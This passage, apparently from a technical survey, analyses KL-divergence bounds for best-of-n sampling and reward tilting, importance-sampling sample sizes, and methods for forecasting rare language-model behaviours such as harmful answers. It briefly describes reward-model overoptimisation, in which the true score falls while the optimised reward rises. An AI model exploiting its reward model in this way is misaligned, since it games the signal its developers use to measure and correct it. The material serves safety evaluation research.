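Ties are allowed, provided that a fixed random rule can reproduce the distribution of winning responses from the winner's reward alone. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition. The table compares the ceiling with the older bound σ·√(2·ln n) and with the exact gain for normal rewards, all in standard deviations.

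| n | Older bound | Ceiling from the KL formula | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 54 | 2.82 | 2.45 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Mroueh and Nitsure use the ceiling to explain curves measured by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. In those curves, the score from the reward model being optimised rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The comparison is qualitative and concerns only the shape of the curves. Checking their height requires σ for responses to a single prompt. Pooling rewards across prompts includes the differences between easy and hard prompts, which inflates σ and makes the ceiling too high. When the KL budget is an average over prompts, the correct σ² is the average of the per-prompt variances.

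The gold score in those experiments eventually fell as KL grew. An upper bound is compatible with this fall but cannot predict it. Mroueh and Nitsure explain it by also assuming that the reward model increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the base model.

The 2024 version of their paper also bounds the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt at finite n. For rewards between −M and M and n = exp(Δ), the bound is

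√(2π) · Mλ · (exp(2Mλ) − 1) · exp(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, but 2Mλ must be at least Δ for a tilt that uses Δ nats, so the middle factor grows faster than the last one shrinks. For any reward distribution, the bound is at least 1.3 nats at a budget of 1 nat and at least 16 nats at a budget of 3. The bound holds without taking a limit, but it is almost uninformative for best-of-20.

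### Chernoff bounds for one draw

The Chernoff bound holds even for a single response. If tilting the base model by Δ nats raises its mean reward to t, then at most a fraction exp(−Δ) of the base model's responses have a reward of t or more. For standard normal rewards and a tilt of 3 nats, t is about 2.45, so at most one response in 20 reaches it.

A lower bound needs some information about the spread of the tilted reward. Lungu and Kontoyiannis state a one-observation inequality for hypothesis tests that supplies one. Take the tilt and the base model as the two hypotheses, and let τ be the standard deviation of the reward under the tilt. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 1 − 1/k² of the tilt's responses score within kτ of t, and the tilt has multiplied the probability of each of those by at most exp(Δ + kλτ). Hence, for any k above 1,

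P(R ≥ t − kτ) ≥ (1 − 1/k²) · exp(−Δ − kλτ).

To get a lower bound on the probability of reaching 2.45, we need a stronger tilt whose mean lies kτ above that threshold. The best choice of k is about 1.1, which gives a lower bound of 0.000006. The upper bound is 0.050, and the true probability is 0.0072.

Knowing the fraction f of the tilt's responses that score above its own mean narrows this range considerably. Those responses exceed t by at most τ/(2f) on average, and Jensen's inequality gives

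P(R ≥ t) ≥ f · exp(−Δ − λτ/(2f)).

For normal rewards, f is 1/2, which raises the lower limit to 0.0021, but the Chernoff bound is still 23 times larger. Counting sampled responses is again better at this budget, since even 1,000 responses from the base model give the probability to within roughly 40%.

### How many samples reweighting needs

A developer can estimate the base model's own probabilities by counting sampled responses. To estimate what a tilt would do, they can use importance sampling, drawing responses from the base model and weighting each by exp(λ·r). In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed that under one condition this takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the distribution sampled. At 3 nats, that would be about 20 responses.

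The condition is that the log-weight, ln[q(y)/p(y)], is concentrated around its mean when responses are drawn from the target. If it typically fluctuates by s nats, exp(D + O(s)) samples are enough and exp(D − O(s)) are too few. In large systems, D grows in proportion to system size and s only to its square root, so s is small relative to D. For normal rewards, s = √(2Δ), which is 24.5 nats when Δ is 300 nats, or 8% of Δ, but 2.45 nats when Δ is 3 nats. If the unspecified constant in front of s is 1, the predicted sample size at 3 nats ranges from about 2 to about 230.

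Twenty responses are far too few for the normal tilt. The best of 20 scores about 1.87 on average, and 72% of the tilt's responses score higher. Truncation to the top 5% meets the condition exactly, since every response it keeps has the same weight, but 36% of the time none of 20 draws falls in the top 5%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an explicit error bound, but they did not try to make it tight. For the normal tilt at 3 nats, the bound does not guarantee an average error below 10% until there are nearly 50 million samples.

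*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) provides a more useful guide. It reviews results that guarantee accuracy when the number of samples is much larger than 1 + χ². At 3 nats, 1 + χ² is 20 for truncation, 27 for best-of-54 and 403 for the normal tilt. About 40,000 samples, which were enough for soft best-of-n, estimate the normal tilt's average weight to within 10%.

For an exponentially distributed reward, χ² is infinite for any tilt above 0.31 nats. Reweighting still converges, but the usual standard errors are invalid. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that reweighting still needs roughly exp(D) samples in such cases, though that many may not be enough.

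### A thousand sampled rewards

At small budgets, the base model produces most of the relevant responses often enough to sample them. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 responses to one prompt and the rewards are normal. To remove random variation from the example, we place the 1,000 rewards at evenly spaced percentiles, so the highest is 3.29. The table shows the results of reweighting them with the λ that would use each budget exactly.

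| Budget, nats | True mean of the tilt | Estimated mean | Estimated KL, nats | Weight on the ten best responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 17% | 166 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.23 | 2.58 | 50% | 21 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 2.63 | 3.67 | 71% | 8 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 3.01 | 5.09 | 92% | 3 |

(The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative.)

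At 1 nat the estimates are good. At 3 nats they are usable but skew toward low rewards, because about a fifth of the tilt's responses would score above the highest reward in a typical sample. The estimated share of the tilt's responses below the base model's 95th percentile is 24%, while the true share is 21%. By 5 nats the single best response carries a third of the weight, so the estimate depends on a handful of responses. A real sample also adds random error, since the highest of 1,000 normal rewards falls outside 2.83 to 3.71 one time in five.

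The effective sample size can be misleading when it is computed from the sample's own weights. At 3 nats, those weights give 21, but the true χ² gives 2.5, because the responses with the largest weights are mostly missing from the sample. For similar reasons, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled weights.

Truncation and best-of-n are easier to estimate. The top 5% of the sample contains 50 responses, enough to estimate the truncated mean to within about 0.1. Best-of-54 has an effective sample size of about 37. A developer who has already trained a policy doesn't need reweighting and can measure the policy's KL divergence directly from 1,000 of its own responses. If the policy resembles the 3-nat normal tilt, the standard error of this estimate is 0.08 nats.

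Taking more samples only slowly increases the KL budget up to which reweighting works. If rewards are normally distributed, a budget of 4.8 nats raises the tilted distribution's mean reward to the score that one base-model response in 1,000 exceeds. A budget of 11.3 nats raises it to the score that one in a million exceeds. Beyond roughly these budgets, a developer with 1,000 or a million samples, respectively, has to extrapolate.

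The normal shape is an assumption about responses the developer has not seen. A sample of 1,000 draws can miss a type of response that a 3-nat policy would produce most of the time. Unless the reward has a known maximum, the sample therefore cannot provide an upper bound on the best 3-nat policy's reward.

### Tests of extrapolated tails

Recent tests of extrapolation for language models mostly concern tails across prompts, meaning how bad the worst of many prompts will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model gives a particular undesired output to each prompt. They transformed these probabilities to a scale on which extreme-value theory predicts a straight tail, and fitted a line to the ten highest. They then extended the line from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

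In their misuse tests, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, and was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to all the transformed values was off by a factor of 250 on average. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line fitted to the top values. Forecasts of how often prompts would cross a danger threshold that no sampled prompt had crossed were more accurate, off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, while the normal fit was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

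These forecasts are useful to someone who would otherwise assume that an unseen failure cannot happen. They are coarse for a KL budget, since a factor of 50 is 3.9 nats. The normal fit's poor results are also a reason to fit only the top of a reward distribution when the top matters most.

Extrapolating pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, has similar difficulties. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) used datasets with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, and predicted the full results from 10 to 1,000 sampled attempts. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method that fits a distribution of problem difficulty consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, and the paper's own method gave the closest predictions.

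*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains why such predictions depend on assumptions. With n attempts per problem, even an unlimited number of problems determines only n moments of the distribution of difficulty. Suppose n is 2. In one benchmark, the model has no chance of solving half of the problems and a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of the others. In another, it is certain to solve 1.2% of the problems and has an 8.9% chance per attempt of solving each of the others. Two attempts per problem give identical statistics for both, but with 100 attempts the model solves half of the first benchmark and nearly all of the second.

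Sometimes a developer can avoid extrapolation by sampling from a different model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to a fixed prompt. They altered a model's internal activations to make such answers common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to recover the original model's probabilities. Across 313 prompts and five models, estimates from 1,000 of these samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall.

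The ordinary samples are a weak check on the rarest cases. A probability of 0.001 produces about ten events in 10,000 draws, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. That many draws cannot confirm one of the reported estimates, 5 × 10⁻¹², or 26 nats. If the altered model rarely produces some type of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

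Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate tail probabilities in stages. They keep the most extreme cases in a sample, generate new ones that are at least as extreme, and repeat with a higher threshold. If each stage keeps a tenth of the cases, an event with probability 1 in 10,000 takes four stages, and no stage requires estimating a probability below one in ten. They applied this to prompts that cause excessively long or repetitive output, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they caution against reading the probabilities as rates in ordinary use.
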